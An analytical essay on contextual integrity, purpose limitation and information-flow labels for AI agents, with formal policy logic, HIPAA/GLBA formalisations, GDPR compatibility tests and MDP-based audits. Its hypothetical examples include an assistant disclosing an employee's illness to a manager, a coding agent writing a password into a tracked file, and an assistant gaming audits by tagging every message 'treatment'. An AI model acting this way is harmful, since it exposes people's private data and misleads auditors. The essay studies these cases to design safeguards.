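In the model, people and organisations send each other messages. Barth and colleagues call them agents, but "principals" avoids confusion with AI agents. A principal can have several roles, such as physician, manager or friend, and each role belongs to one context. Information takes the form of attributes, such as a person's address or diagnosis.

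*Privacy in Context*, a lecture by Radics (2009), summarises how the model changes over time. A knowledge state lists who knows which attribute of whom. When one principal sends another a message, its contents are added to what the recipient knows. Computation rules let principals derive further attributes from those they know, such as a postcode from an address. A trace is the sequence of these states and actions, and a policy is a formula that must be true of the whole trace.

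DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, restate the general form of a policy. With the contents of the message written out, it is:

□ ∀p₁, p₂, q, m, t : send(p₁, p₂, m) ∧ contains(m, q, t) → (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ | At every point in the trace |
| ∀p₁, p₂, q, m, t | For every sender p₁, recipient p₂, data subject q, message m and attribute t |
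| send(p₁, p₂, m) | p₁ sends m to p₂ |
| contains(m, q, t) | m contains attribute t of q |
| ∧, ∨, → | And, or, if … then |
| φ⁺ | A positive norm, which can permit the flow |
| φ⁻ | A negative norm, which sets a condition the flow must meet |

Whenever someone sends a message that contains information about a person, at least one positive norm must permit the flow and every negative norm must hold. Four of the five flow parameters have their own variables, while the fifth, the transmission principle, is written into the norms as a condition on what has already happened or must happen later.

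A positive norm has the form θ ∧ ψ and a negative norm has the form θ → ψ, where θ describes the roles and the type of information, and ψ is the condition on past or future events. If a flow does not match θ, a positive norm is false and so does not permit the flow, while a negative norm is automatically true and so does not block it. In legal texts, "only" often signals a negative norm. For example, Nissenbaum quotes a rule that a healthcare organisation can disclose psychotherapy notes to the patient only with the psychiatrist's prior approval.

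### The doctor's email as a formula

A small policy for the employee's assistant could have three positive norms and one negative norm. The symbol ◆ means "at some earlier time".

- φ₁⁺: physician(p₁, q) ∧ p₂ = q. A doctor may write to a patient about the patient.
- φ₂⁺: p₁ = q ∧ assistant(p₂, q). The employee may give the assistant any information about the employee.
- φ₃⁺: assistant(p₁, q) ∧ manager(p₂, q). The assistant may report on the employee to the manager.
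- φ₁⁻: manager(p₂, q) ∧ health(t) → ◆ send(q, p₁, consent(p₂, t)). A manager may receive health information about the employee only if the employee has told the sender that this is all right.

The doctor's email satisfies φ₁⁺, and the negative norm φ₁⁻ does not apply because the recipient is not the employee's manager. When the assistant reads the email on the employee's behalf, φ₂⁺ permits the flow. The draft to the manager contains two attributes, the late report and the treatment. The late report passes because φ₃⁺ permits it and it is not health information. The treatment also satisfies φ₃⁺, but it fails φ₁⁻ because the trace contains no consent message. The formula must hold for every attribute in a message, so the whole draft fails. The draft passes if the assistant removes the words about treatment or the employee consents first.

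Norms can also create duties for the future. Suppose the company adds a second negative norm, with ◇ meaning "at some later time":

- φ₂⁻: manager(p₂, q) ∧ health(t) → ◇ send(p₁, q, notice(m)). Whoever gives the manager health information must later send the employee a notice with a copy of the message.

Barth and colleagues distinguish two kinds of compliance for such cases. An action weakly complies if it satisfies every requirement that applies so far. It strongly complies if there is also some possible future in which the principals can meet all the remaining duties.

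The example policy now contains a mistake that only the stronger test detects. After the employee has consented, the assistant can send the update and weakly comply, because the notice is not due yet. But the notice would itself contain health information, and no positive norm allows the assistant to send the employee such information. The assistant therefore cannot send the required notice without breaking the policy, so the original update does not strongly comply. A fourth positive norm permitting the notice would fix this. A person reading five short norms might have noticed the gap, but it would be easier to miss in a real policy, which can have hundreds of clauses.

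At first, programs could not enforce every norm that this logic could express. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the 2006 logic used first-order formulas, whose variables can range over all people and all messages, but its enforcement methods handled only propositional formulas, which have no such variables. Later researchers extended enforcement to larger parts of first-order logic.

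### What language-model research leaves out

Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu argued in a 2025 position paper that research on language models applies contextual integrity without adopting the theory's fundamental tenets. They warned that this could lead to wrong conclusions and flawed designs.

*Context Reasoner* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train language models to reason about privacy and safety rules, defines a context as a set of values for the five parameters. A flow complies if, for each combination of subject, sender, recipient and information type in it, at least one transmission principle is true. This definition works like the positive half of the 2006 formula and has no separate place for negative norms. The assistant's original draft would pass under it because one principle, "the assistant may report to the manager", is true.

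One could repair the example by writing the consent requirement into that principle. But every permission would then have to list all its possible exceptions, and adding a prohibition would mean revising every permission. The definition also omits the purposes of the context, so it cannot be used to judge whether a norm is good. The trained model may still consider prohibitions when it reads a legal text, since the definition does not determine everything the model learns. But a test based on this definition could count a flow as compliant when it is not compliant under the theory.

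### Health and banking law in logic

Examples with four or five norms do not show that the approach works on real law. DeYoung and colleagues tested it on two American statutes. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (GLBA) covers financial privacy, and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers health information. They formalised seven sections of the HIPAA rules and two of the GLBA rules. The results, including explanations, take up more than 100 pages for HIPAA and 13 for GLBA, according to the companion report, *Privacy Policy Specification and Audit in a Fixed-Point Logic* (DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, 2010).

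The two laws have different defaults. HIPAA has positive norms, so a disclosure needs a clause that permits it. The GLBA formalisation has only negative norms for disclosures, so a bank may disclose anything that no clause forbids. A company writing norms for an agent has to choose between these defaults. If it requires a positive norm for every flow, the agent will often stop at harmless cases that nobody foresaw, but without that requirement the agent will let unforeseen harmful flows through.

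The logic of 2006 was not expressive enough for either statute. DeYoung and colleagues had to add three main features:

- **Purposes.** HIPAA lets a healthcare organisation disclose health information for treatment, payment or its own operations. The extended logic arranges purposes in a hierarchy, so that a blood test counts as a kind of treatment.
- **Clock time.** The original logic could express that one event comes after another, but not that it comes within 30 days. GLBA requires financial institutions to send customers a privacy notice at least once a year.
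- **Rules that refer to themselves.** Under GLBA, a firm that receives customer information from a bank may generally pass it to an outside company only if the bank could lawfully have sent it there directly. Permission for one flow then depends on permission for another.

The self-referring rule would suit chains of AI agents. If one agent gives another a summary of a customer's file, the second could pass it on only if the first was allowed to make the same disclosure. Otherwise, a forbidden flow could happen in two permitted steps. The second agent may not know what the first was allowed to do. DeYoung and colleagues faced the same problem with firms, which cannot observe everything other firms do. In their model, the receiving firm asks whether the sender could have made the disclosure itself, and the sender has a duty to answer correctly.

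Some provisions could not be formalised because they do not regulate particular actions. For example, GLBA requires government agencies to establish "appropriate standards" for the security of customer records, which no sequence of messages can satisfy or violate. For other provisions, the researchers wrote formulas with gaps. Where HIPAA requires someone to act "promptly", the formula contains a time limit whose value somebody has to fill in.

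Two other gaps matter more for agents. First, the formulas check a disclosure's purpose only by reading a tag that the sender attaches to the message. An assistant that labelled every message "treatment" would satisfy these conditions, whatever it was doing. What it means to act for a purpose is a separate problem, which the law of purpose limitation also has to solve. Second, the formulas use the predicate contains(m, q, t), which DeYoung and colleagues give as an example of a predicate that a program cannot evaluate from the trace. They recommend that the duties assigned to software not include such predicates.

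The general formula uses that predicate for every message. In a hospital database, a field labelled "diagnosis" could supply the answer, but with free text, something has to read the words and decide whether they reveal an illness. Language models make this more practical than it was in 2010, but a misreading would still affect the verdict, as in VACCINE.

### Audits that return a remainder

Because of conditions like these, Datta (2011) concluded that preventive access control was not enough to enforce such privacy policies, and turned to auditing what organisations had already done. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents an audit algorithm that works even when the log is incomplete. Its logic can express every clause of the HIPAA Privacy Rule that concerns transmissions, and it marks subjective concepts as predicates that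 the algorithm does not try to interpret.

The published version, *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011), calls the algorithm "reduce". It takes a policy and a log, replaces parts of the policy with true or false where it can decide them from the log, simplifies the formula, and returns what remains as a residual policy. When the log grows, the algorithm runs again on the residual policy.

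Suppose a clinic sends a blood test to a specialist under a clause that permits disclosures to healthcare providers for treatment. The log shows that the recipient is a provider, so the algorithm removes that condition from the formula. The residual policy is then the claim that the purpose was treatment, which a human auditor has to check. If a patient asks for records that the clinic must supply within 30 days, and the log covers only the first ten, the algorithm leaves the deadline condition open and can settle it later without human help.

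The remainder can therefore contain both facts that will appear in a later log and questions of purpose or belief that an auditor cannot settle from any log. The auditor needs to separate the two, because waiting helps only with the facts. Questions of purpose come up often because permission to disclose health information under HIPAA frequently depends on the purpose of the disclosure.

An audit suits a hospital, whose staff know that somebody may check their work and hold them responsible. It is less suitable for a password in a public repository, which other people may have copied before the audit begins. Software could run the same procedure before an agent's tool call, immediately settling the conditions on roles and past events and asking the user about the rest. How well this worked would depend on how often it had to ask, since people who receive many such questions tend to approve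 them without reading.

### Overlapping contexts

The logic assigns each role to one context, but people have several roles at once. If the employee's manager is also a close friend, the norms of friendship may permit sharing news of the illness with them while workplace norms do not. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish holding a role from acting in it, so a norm can apply only when the recipient is acting as a manager. Software would still have to find out which role is active, and the person may use the same email address for both.

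Participants sometimes disagree about what the context is. Proponents of contextual integrity have compared a search engine to a public library, whose users are researchers and can expect the library to keep their reading private. Diamantis points out that Google would probably describe the users as consumers of its services, and that advertisers and people who publish web pages might have their own descriptions. Each description brings different norms, and the theory offers no obvious way to choose between them.

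A company can partly avoid this dispute for its own agents by declaring that everything sent from a work account falls under workplace norms. This makes the rule enforceable, but the rule could still be wrong, because the employee may reasonably have thought of a message to a friend at work as private.

### Inferred information

Information can also spread without being stated in any message. If the assistant leaves out the illness but tells the manager that the employee has appointments at a cancer clinic every Tuesday, the manager will infer the illness.

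In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum describes such inferences as movement up a "data food chain", in which higher-order data depend on lower-order data. The best-known example is the American retailer Target, which used customers' purchases to work out who was pregnant. Nissenbaum rejects the common assumption among companies that they may use whatever they infer from properly obtained records. Pregnancy is a different type of information from a shopping list, so its flow needs its own justification, even if the inference is statistically sound.

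An inference can also justify tighter norms for the data it is drawn from. The United States proposed registering buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser because terrorists had made bombs with it, even though most buyers use it harmlessly. Similarly, calls to restrict the flow of social security numbers grew once people realised that the numbers made identity fraud possible.

The computation rules in the 2006 logic can represent inferences that someone has listed beforehand. A rule could state that regular appointments at a cancer clinic reveal a probable diagnosis, and the policy could then treat the appointments as health information. But nobody can list every such connection, and many depend on what the recipient already knows. For example, one manager may infer much more than another from "Out on Tuesday again."

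Nissenbaum considers raw data an even harder case for the theory. A mouse click reaches a computer as an electrical pulse. People have norms about a search for syphilis on a medical website, but not about the pulse that may help carry it out. Someone must therefore work out what the data mean before using the theory to judge the flow.

### Settings without settled norms

Agents create settings for which no norms exist yet. People have had centuries to work out what a doctor may tell an employer, but they have only just begun to consider what one company's assistant may tell another company's assistant, or what an agent may save in a memory that other agents read.

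In March 2026, thirty experts on the security and privacy of AI agents met in Valencia. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports that existing legal duties attach to particular roles and sectors and do not fit neatly onto an agent's workflow, which may involve a model, tools, stored memories and other agents from different suppliers. Contextual integrity depends on roles in much the same way. The paper adds that organisations cannot measure compliance without explicit boundaries on what an agent may do.

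Whether the theory needs revision depends partly on how one describes the agent. If the assistant is only a tool the employee uses to read and write, its reading of the doctor's email is not a separate flow, and the old norms cover the message to the manager. If it is a participant, it is also a recipient, and its role is unclear. Nissenbaum stresses that it matters whether a recipient is a doctor or simply "Person A", because the role of doctor carries a function, training and obligations. An assistant has a function, but there is no general agreement about its obligations. "Participant" seems the more accurate description of an assistant that keeps the email for months, or whose supplier can read it.

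Nissenbaum had already changed the procedure for cases without a precedent. An evaluator can describe the flows by the five parameters and go straight to interests, values and purposes, without first comparing the flows with an established practice. This lets the evaluator judge a new setting, but it removes the quick first verdict, which is the part that software can reproduce. A rule engine has no norm to apply until somebody completes the evaluation and writes one down.

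For this reason, the problem with agents seems to be a shortage of norms more than a fault in the five parameters. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023) reached a compatible view of their own project before agents were common. In *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, they reported progress on enforcing norms that restrict flows and on deriving the legitimacy of norms from a context's purpose, but found that more work was needed on how contexts form and acquire their purposes.

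Nissenbaum does support one revision, adding a sixth parameter for how information is used. Anupam Datta, a co-author of the 2006 logic, has urged this because American privacy law refers to use so often. In 2019 Nissenbaum was "increasingly persuaded" that it might be necessary, partly because a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds them, even where the law would restrict a transfer between the two. The five existing parameters describe how information reaches a recipient, but an agent that already has information in its context window can use it for many different tasks.

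### What a machine can check

Each parameter has a part that software can read from its records and a part that requires interpretation.

| Parameter | What software can check | What needs interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Which account or agent made the tool call | On whose behalf it acts, and in which role |
| Recipient | The address, and who has access to a file or repository | Whether the person is acting as a manager or a friend |
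| Data subject | The name or number in a structured record | Whom a sentence is about when it gives no name |
| Information type | Exact strings and labelled fields | Paraphrases, and what a reader could infer |
| Transmission principle | Recorded consent, the order of events and time limits | Whether vague words amount to consent, and the purpose or belief behind an action |

The middle column is largest in closed settings with structured records, such as a hospital database, and smallest in ordinary correspondence. The way someone gives consent can move a norm from one column to the other. If the employee ticks a box labelled "share health information with my manager", the software can look up that consent, but if the employee writes "just tell her why it's late", someone has to decide whether that includes mentioning the treatment.

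*The VACCINE Framework for Building DLP Systems* (2017), an earlier description of the email system, states that a correct implementation would guarantee that the system allows exactly the flows that adhere to the given norms. The guarantee covers the engine that applies the norms, but not the choice of norms or the accuracy of the facts.

The developer's password mostly falls in the middle column, although the formula requires a data subject q and the password has no obvious one. The policy writer could enter the developer's name, and the check would work.

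## Purpose limitation in law and as a formal condition

Software that applies the logical version of American health law reads the purpose of a disclosure from a tag that the sender attaches. Under European data protection law a tag is not enough, because an organisation has to judge whether a new use of personal data is compatible with its reason for collecting them. This judgement is hard to automate. Determining what an action was for is a narrower problem that is also hard to automate, although researchers have found a precise definition that settles some cases.

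### The compatibility test

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation use personal data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the original one. The regulation defines processing to include almost anything one can do with personal data, such as retrieving, consulting or transmitting it. An AI assistant therefore processes an email when reading it and again when using it in a draft.

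The duty falls on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. If a company connects an assistant to its employees' work mailboxes, the company is normally the controller. The regulation exempts people who process data for purely personal or household reasons, such as someone who lets an assistant sort family letters. It still applies to companies that provide the means for that processing, including the assistant's supplier.

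Article 6(4) sets out how to test a new purpose. No test is necessary if the person has consented, or if the new use rests on a law that protects certain public interests. Otherwise, in the wording that the European Union adopted in 2016, the controller must consider at least the following:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned;
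- the nature of the data, in particular whether they belong to a special category such as health data;
- the possible consequences for those people;
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing identifying details with codes).

The mention of context brings the law close to contextual integrity. Recital 50, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, connects context with what people can reasonably expect given their relationship with the controller. The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities, had developed a similar test under an earlier directive. According to *Compatibility test*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Working Party saw compatibility as a way to limit controllers' use of people's data and make that use more predictable.

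The regulation gives the factors no weights, and the list is open, so a controller may have to consider other things too.

### The illness under the test

Suppose the company's assistant searches the work mailbox, finds the doctor's email, and sends the manager a status update that mentions the treatment, without showing the employee the update. To apply the test, the company needs an original purpose. The doctor's purpose was to treat a patient, while the company's was presumably to let employees correspond so that it can run its business. Contextual integrity would start from the norms of the clinic, but the legal test arguably starts from the company's purpose.

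For comparison, suppose another employee sends the company a sick note to claim sick pay, and the assistant forwards it to the payroll office.

| Factor | The illness in the status update | The sick note sent to payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Weak, because the company keeps mailboxes for correspondence | Close, because payroll needs the note |
| Context of collection | The doctor wrote to a patient in confidence | The employee gave the company the note for this reason |
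| Nature of the data | Health | Health |
| Consequences | The manager may treat the employee differently | The employee gets paid |
| Safeguards | None, because nobody checks the draft | Only payroll staff can open the note |

The status update probably fails the test and the sick note probably passes, although both contain health data. Few people would find these cases difficult, but most of the cells in the table contain judgements. Software could look up only a few of the facts behind them, such as who can open the note.

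If the employee reads the assistant's draft and sends it, the employee has chosen to tell the manager. Asking for a status update is not enough for consent by itself, because the regulation requires consent to be specific, informed and unambiguous, and the employee did not know that the assistant had found the email.

Data minimisation, the next principle in Article 5, may offer a simpler reason to leave the illness out. It requires personal data to be limited to what is necessary for the purpose. If the purpose is to give an update on the week's work, the manager needs to know that a report is late but not which treatment the employee has started. This principle is useful for agents because it applies even when nobody has changed the purpose.

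### Permitted purposes and passwords

HIPAA instead lists permitted purposes, and healthcare providers need the patient's authorisation for anything else, as Tschantz, Datta and Wing note in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). A list is easier to program than a set of factors to weigh, since the software only has to find the purpose on the list. But it is less flexible, because a harmless new use must wait until someone amends the list.

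The developer's password may fall outside purpose limitation, which applies only to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A random string that opens a test database relates to a machine. The case for treating the password as personal data is much stronger if it belongs to a named employee's account.

The regulation can still matter because of what the password protects. Article 5(1)(f) requires appropriate security for personal data, and this would apply to the database of medical records whose owner password Apiiro found in a public settings file. But this duty to protect the records does not limit the purposes for which an agent may use the password.

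### Reform proposals and guidance

The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation on 19 November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package, according to William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package*. One change would amend Article 5(1)(b), which already treats further use for scientific research as compatible, subject to safeguards. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that research would count as compatible regardless of Article 6(4). It also warns that a wider definition of research could let companies use the exception for commercial AI development. A 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, put back a reference to Article 6(4) but still required no additional test for research.

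The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), they kept the existing definition of personal data, so the doubt about bare passwords would remain.

Another provision could affect agents more directly. According to *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy campaign group noyb, the Council's text presumes that companies have a legitimate interest in processing personal data "in the context of AI". noyb expects this to leave companies with almost no limits. However, a legitimate interest is a legal ground for processing data, which does not by itself make a new purpose compatible with an old one. The effect on purpose limitation may therefore be smaller than noyb fears, though it would depend on the final wording.

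The Council's position is only a basis for negotiation, and on 17 November netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) still described the changes as planned. The 2016 wording was therefore still the law then. The research amendment would make little difference to the status update, because the update would not count as research.

Data protection authorities also publish guidance, which explains the law but cannot change it. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), covers organisations that use agents to process personal data, but not domestic use. It describes an agent as a means of processing data, and one agent can serve several kinds of processing. A company therefore cannot settle the purpose of each kind by approving the agent once.

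The AEPD separates threats that arise in authorised use from those caused by unauthorised activity, such as prompt injection. The first group includes missing policies on data access, unfiltered unstructured information, excessive retention and a lack of compartments in the agent's memory. The AEPD lists measures such as cataloguing unstructured sources, filtering data streams, setting strict retention periods and controlling the parameters of tool calls.

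Separate memory compartments could keep a remark about medication out of a later cover letter. They would not keep the illness out of the status update, because the assistant finds the doctor's email when it searches the inbox to write that update. A filter on the data stream could keep the illness out if it recognised what the email was about.

### Actions as parts of a plan

Both the European test and the American list require somebody to work out what an action is for. Tschantz and colleagues argue that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. The plan does not have to succeed. A doctor who orders a test that finds nothing still ordered it for diagnosis.

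To compare this definition with ordinary usage, Tschantz and colleagues surveyed people online and analysed 187 responses. The participants read scenarios about a hospital whose policy was to share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% thought the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the case worker planned only to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% thought the case worker had broken it. The scenarios stated the plans outright, which may have made participants pay more attention to them.

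The formal version uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of planning under uncertainty. It has five components:

- a set S of states, which are situations the actor can be in;
- a set A of actions;
- a transition function t, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function r, which measures how well an action in a given state serves the purpose;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

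Each purpose has its own reward function. The value of taking action a in state s, and then acting as well as possible, is:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ t(s, a)(s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the value of the best action available there. An action can be for the purpose only if no other action in the same state has a higher value. The actor can also stop, which has a value of zero. Any other action with a value of zero or less is redundant, so it does not count as being for the purpose.

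In the paper's main example, a physician takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns, which has a new technique for analysing X-rays. The physician may do this only for treatment. The X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis with probability 0.9. If it is unclear, the practice's test leads to a diagnosis with probability 0.8. A diagnosis is worth 12, and a second opinion adds nothing. With an illustrative γ of 0.9, the values for the purpose of treatment are:

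| Situation | Diagnose at once | Send the record | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray | 12 | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 0 |
| Unclear X-ray | Not possible | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 0 |

Sending a clear X-ray delays the diagnosis without any medical benefit. If the log shows that the physician sent one, the auditor can conclude that the physician was not planning only for treatment. Sending an unclear X-ray is the best available option for treatment, so the auditor finds no violation.

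However, the physician's practice also makes a profit from each referral, set at 9 in the model. A physician who cared only about profit would send an unclear X-ray too, so an auditor could not determine the purpose from that one referral. Tschantz and colleagues add that the physician's whole strategy could be the same for either purpose. This seems to be a mistake, because with these rewards a profit-seeking physician would also send the clear X-rays. An auditor with records of many patients could therefore catch such a physician, but not one who welcomes the profit and refers only patients who need a referral.

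### What an audit can prove

An auditor can rule out a purpose for an action but cannot establish that a purpose was the real one. Whether an audit can prove a violation or compliance therefore depends on how the policy is worded. If a policy allows an action only for treatment, an action that fits no treatment plan proves a violation. If a policy forbids actions for profit, an action that fits no profit plan proves compliance. Under either policy, an action that does fit such a plan proves neither.

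Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires a company that acts as a controller to be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles, including purpose limitation. A log can show that an agent behaved as if it were pursuing the stated purpose, but the company would need other evidence, such as the instructions it gave the agent and the limits it placed on the agent's tools.

Agents may provide some of this evidence themselves, since many write out a plan before they act. The plan might not mention everything that influenced the agent, so an auditor should check whether the agent's actions match the plan.

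The method also needs a model of every relevant state, action and probability. In 2012, Tschantz and colleagues' program took between 1.3 and 27 seconds to audit behaviour in models with 1,088 states, and between 4 and 70 minutes in models with 16,250. Computers are faster now, but a coding agent's possible states include every combination of contents its files could have, which is too many to list.

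A more practical approach is to use a small model to work out a simple rule in advance. The researchers considered a regional database of medical records, which physicians may read only for treatment. A physician could read the record of someone who might become a patient, or spend the time studying medical literature, which helps with every patient. If the chance of seeing a particular patient is 1 in 10,000, reading the record would have to improve that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would to be the better use of time. The database's managers could therefore bar physicians from reading a record unless they have reason to expect the patient. Software could check this rule against a list of appointments without solving the model again.

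### The coding agent's plan

The same definition gives a surprising result for the coding agent. Suppose the company allows the agent to use the database password only to repair the failing test. A run in which the test passes is worth 10, and γ is again 0.9. After reading the settings file, the agent has two options:

- It writes the password into the tracked configuration file and then runs the test. The value is 0.9 × 10 = 9.
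- It stores the password in an environment variable, which the operating system keeps outside the project, makes the configuration file refer to that variable, and then runs the test. The value is 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

Leaking the password is the better plan because it takes one fewer step. An audit would find that the option that avoids the leak was not for the purpose of repairing the test, since the agent could have repaired it sooner. The agent can therefore act only for the permitted purpose and still put the password where anyone with access to the repository can read it.

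Adding a penalty of more than 0.9 for writing the password into the tracked file would give the careful option the higher value. But someone would have to specify in the model which files are tracked, which string is the password and how bad the exposure would be. The model would then be enforcing a norm about information flows that someone had put into the reward function.

The purpose restriction does catch some leaks. If the agent copies the password into a project document after the test has passed, the copying does not help the repair, so it has a value of zero and the audit would flag it as redundant.

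### From actions to the use of information

An auditor can see in a log that someone opened a record, but not which parts of it they used. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2013), in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, extended the definition to deal with this. In their example, an advertising network promises not to use visitors' gender for marketing, but its database returns the gender along with other details. The network can show one of three advertisements, with these rewards:

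| Advertisement | Female visitor | Male visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |

The extended model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner does not know the current state for certain but makes observations and updates its beliefs. To model the promise, the researchers merge all observations that differ only in the forbidden information, so a record for a woman and an otherwise identical record for a man become the same observation. They then work out the best plan for a network that simulates ignorance of that information.

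If the network uses gender, it looks up the record and shows the matching advertisement, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 when the record includes the gender. If it ignores gender, and half of the visitors are women, advertisements 1 and 3 are each worth 6 on average, and advertisement 2 is worth 7. A network that keeps its promise will therefore show advertisement 2 to everyone. If it shows advertisement 1, the auditor has found a violation, or at least behaviour that does not fit the model.

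The auditor has to decide exactly what the network must ignore. This could be only the gender listed in the record, or also whether a gender is listed at all. An employer would face the same choice with the status update. If the assistant must ignore only what the doctor wrote, it could still tell the manager that the employee has been in touch with a doctor.

The 2013 paper defines compliance in two ways. The cognitive definition requires the network to choose its plan in simulated ignorance. The behaviourist definition requires only that its actions match such a plan, which is all an outside observer can check. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate the difference with two equally effective versions of advertisement 2. A network that shows one version to women and the other to men has used gender, even though each choice fits an allowed plan. An assistant usually has many equally good ways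 to phrase an update, so the illness could influence its wording in the same way.

The cognitive definition implies a form of noninterference, a standard property in computer security which means that a system behaves the same way whatever the value of the protected information. An auditor usually cannot test this on a person, but a company can test it on its own agent. It could replace the doctor's email with one about a different illness, run the task again and compare the updates. Because language models often produce different text each time, the company would need many runs to distinguish the effect of the email from chance.

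### Purpose and the five flow parameters

Several parts of the legal test have a counterpart among the five flow parameters.

| Flow parameter | Nearest element of purpose limitation |
|---|---|
| Sender | The controller, if it discloses the data |
| Recipient | No factor of its own, although a new recipient can change the consequences |
| Data subject | The person's relationship with the controller |
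| Information type | The nature of the data |
| Transmission principle | Consent or a legal provision, either of which can make the test unnecessary |

The two standards can still give different results. Suppose a manager properly learns of an illness to arrange sick leave, and later considers it when deciding whom to promote. The purpose has changed, but the information has not moved, so the five parameters describe no new flow. Nissenbaum's possible sixth parameter, for how information is used, would cover this case.

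A flow can also fit its declared purpose but break the norms of the setting it came from. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes "compositional privacy harm", which has three conditions: every step is lawful on its own, the harm would not have happened if any step had been missing, and the final result breaks the norms of the original setting or a law that protects the information there.

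In their example, X has survived cancer and has a legal right not to tell insurers about the diagnosis. X turns on a chatbot's memory and talks to it about the fear that the cancer will return. Later, X asks the same chatbot for help with an insurance questionnaire. The chatbot's draft answers leave out the cancer but mention routine hospital check-ups and time off work for health reasons. X submits them, and the insurer's software rates X as a higher risk.

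KC and colleagues consider the objection that the chatbot already violated purpose limitation when it used the earlier conversation in the questionnaire. They reply that the company's declared purpose was "personalised assistance", which covers both conversations. In their view, the objection would work only if the law required purposes to be tied to the context in which someone shared the information, and the law does not require this.

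Article 6(4) does mention the context of collection, but a company has to apply that test only when the purpose changes. If one broad purpose covers everything a chatbot does, the company never has to apply the test. However, Article 5(1)(b) requires purposes to be "specified", and a purpose as broad as personalised assistance may not be, so the example is less clearly lawful than the definition requires. X also had a chance to read the answers before submitting them, but may not have realised what an insurer would infer.

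Even if one step was unlawful, someone reviewing only the chatbot would find a secure memory that X had chosen to use, and someone reviewing only the insurer would find software assessing the answers X gave. Neither would see that information from a private conversation had affected an insurance decision. KC and colleagues suggest that a system should record the context in which it received information and restrict later use accordingly. The AEPD's memory compartments would be one way to do this.

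### Purpose labels

Engineers can approximate purpose limitation by labelling data with its permitted purposes and each task with its purpose, then blocking any use where the two do not match. Hayati and Abadi, whose work Tschantz and colleagues discuss, showed how to do this in Jif, an extension of Java. If information labelled for one purpose can reach code labelled for another, the compiler reports an error before the program runs. Meta also uses purpose labels in its systems.

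A machine can perform this check quickly and exactly, but someone has to choose the labels. Tschantz and colleagues object that labels on code ignore the circumstances of an action. In the hospital example, the same software could send both clear and unclear X-rays, but only sending the unclear ones serves treatment.

The legal test also depends on circumstances. A new purpose can be compatible with the original one without being the same, and the consequences and safeguards may change after someone labels the data. A company could keep a list of compatible pairs, such as sick notes and payroll, and review it from time to time. The software would then apply the company's latest judgement, which could still be legally wrong.

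Labelling an agent's task is also difficult, because people make requests in ordinary language and something has to translate each request into a purpose. If the company labels everything the assistant does "assistance", every use will match. If it labels the status update "weekly reporting", the software will block the doctor's email, but also a customer's email explaining why a project is late, unless someone has already labelled that email for reporting.

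## What labels and taint tracking can guarantee

A label that lists who may read a piece of information involves less guesswork than a purpose label, which depends on someone's guess about what a task is for. Software can also calculate exactly with lists of permitted readers. Computer scientists worked out the method for ordinary programs in the 1970s, and it can be applied to AI agents, though with drawbacks.

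### Denning's lattice

Access control restricts who can open a file but not where its contents go afterwards. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) controls those later flows by giving every file, variable and user a security class. A flow relation defines which classes may pass information to which others. When a program combines data from two classes, the result belongs to their join, the least restrictive class that may receive information from both. Before the program writes the result to a destination with a fixed class, the software checks whether information in the join class may flow there.

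Denning showed that the classes form a lattice, a structure in which any two elements have a join. In a system with medical, financial and criminal records, for example, each class is a set of these categories, and the join of two classes is their union. A report based on a medical record and a bank statement belongs to the class {medical, financial}, so it may go only to places cleared for both categories.

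The flow relation has to be transitive, meaning that if A may flow to B and B may flow to C, then A may flow to C. Software can therefore check one step at a time, because a series of permitted steps never produces a forbidden flow. However, a transitive relation can't express some reasonable norms. A company may want health information to reach managers only through the personnel office, but if the flows into that office and from it to managers are both permitted, the direct flow is permitted too.

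### Permitted readers

Costa and colleagues also describe a lattice in which each label is the set of people who may read the data. The join of two labels is their intersection, since only someone who may read both inputs may read what an agent makes from them. The software sends a message labeled S to a channel only if R ⊆ S, where R is the set of people who can read the channel.

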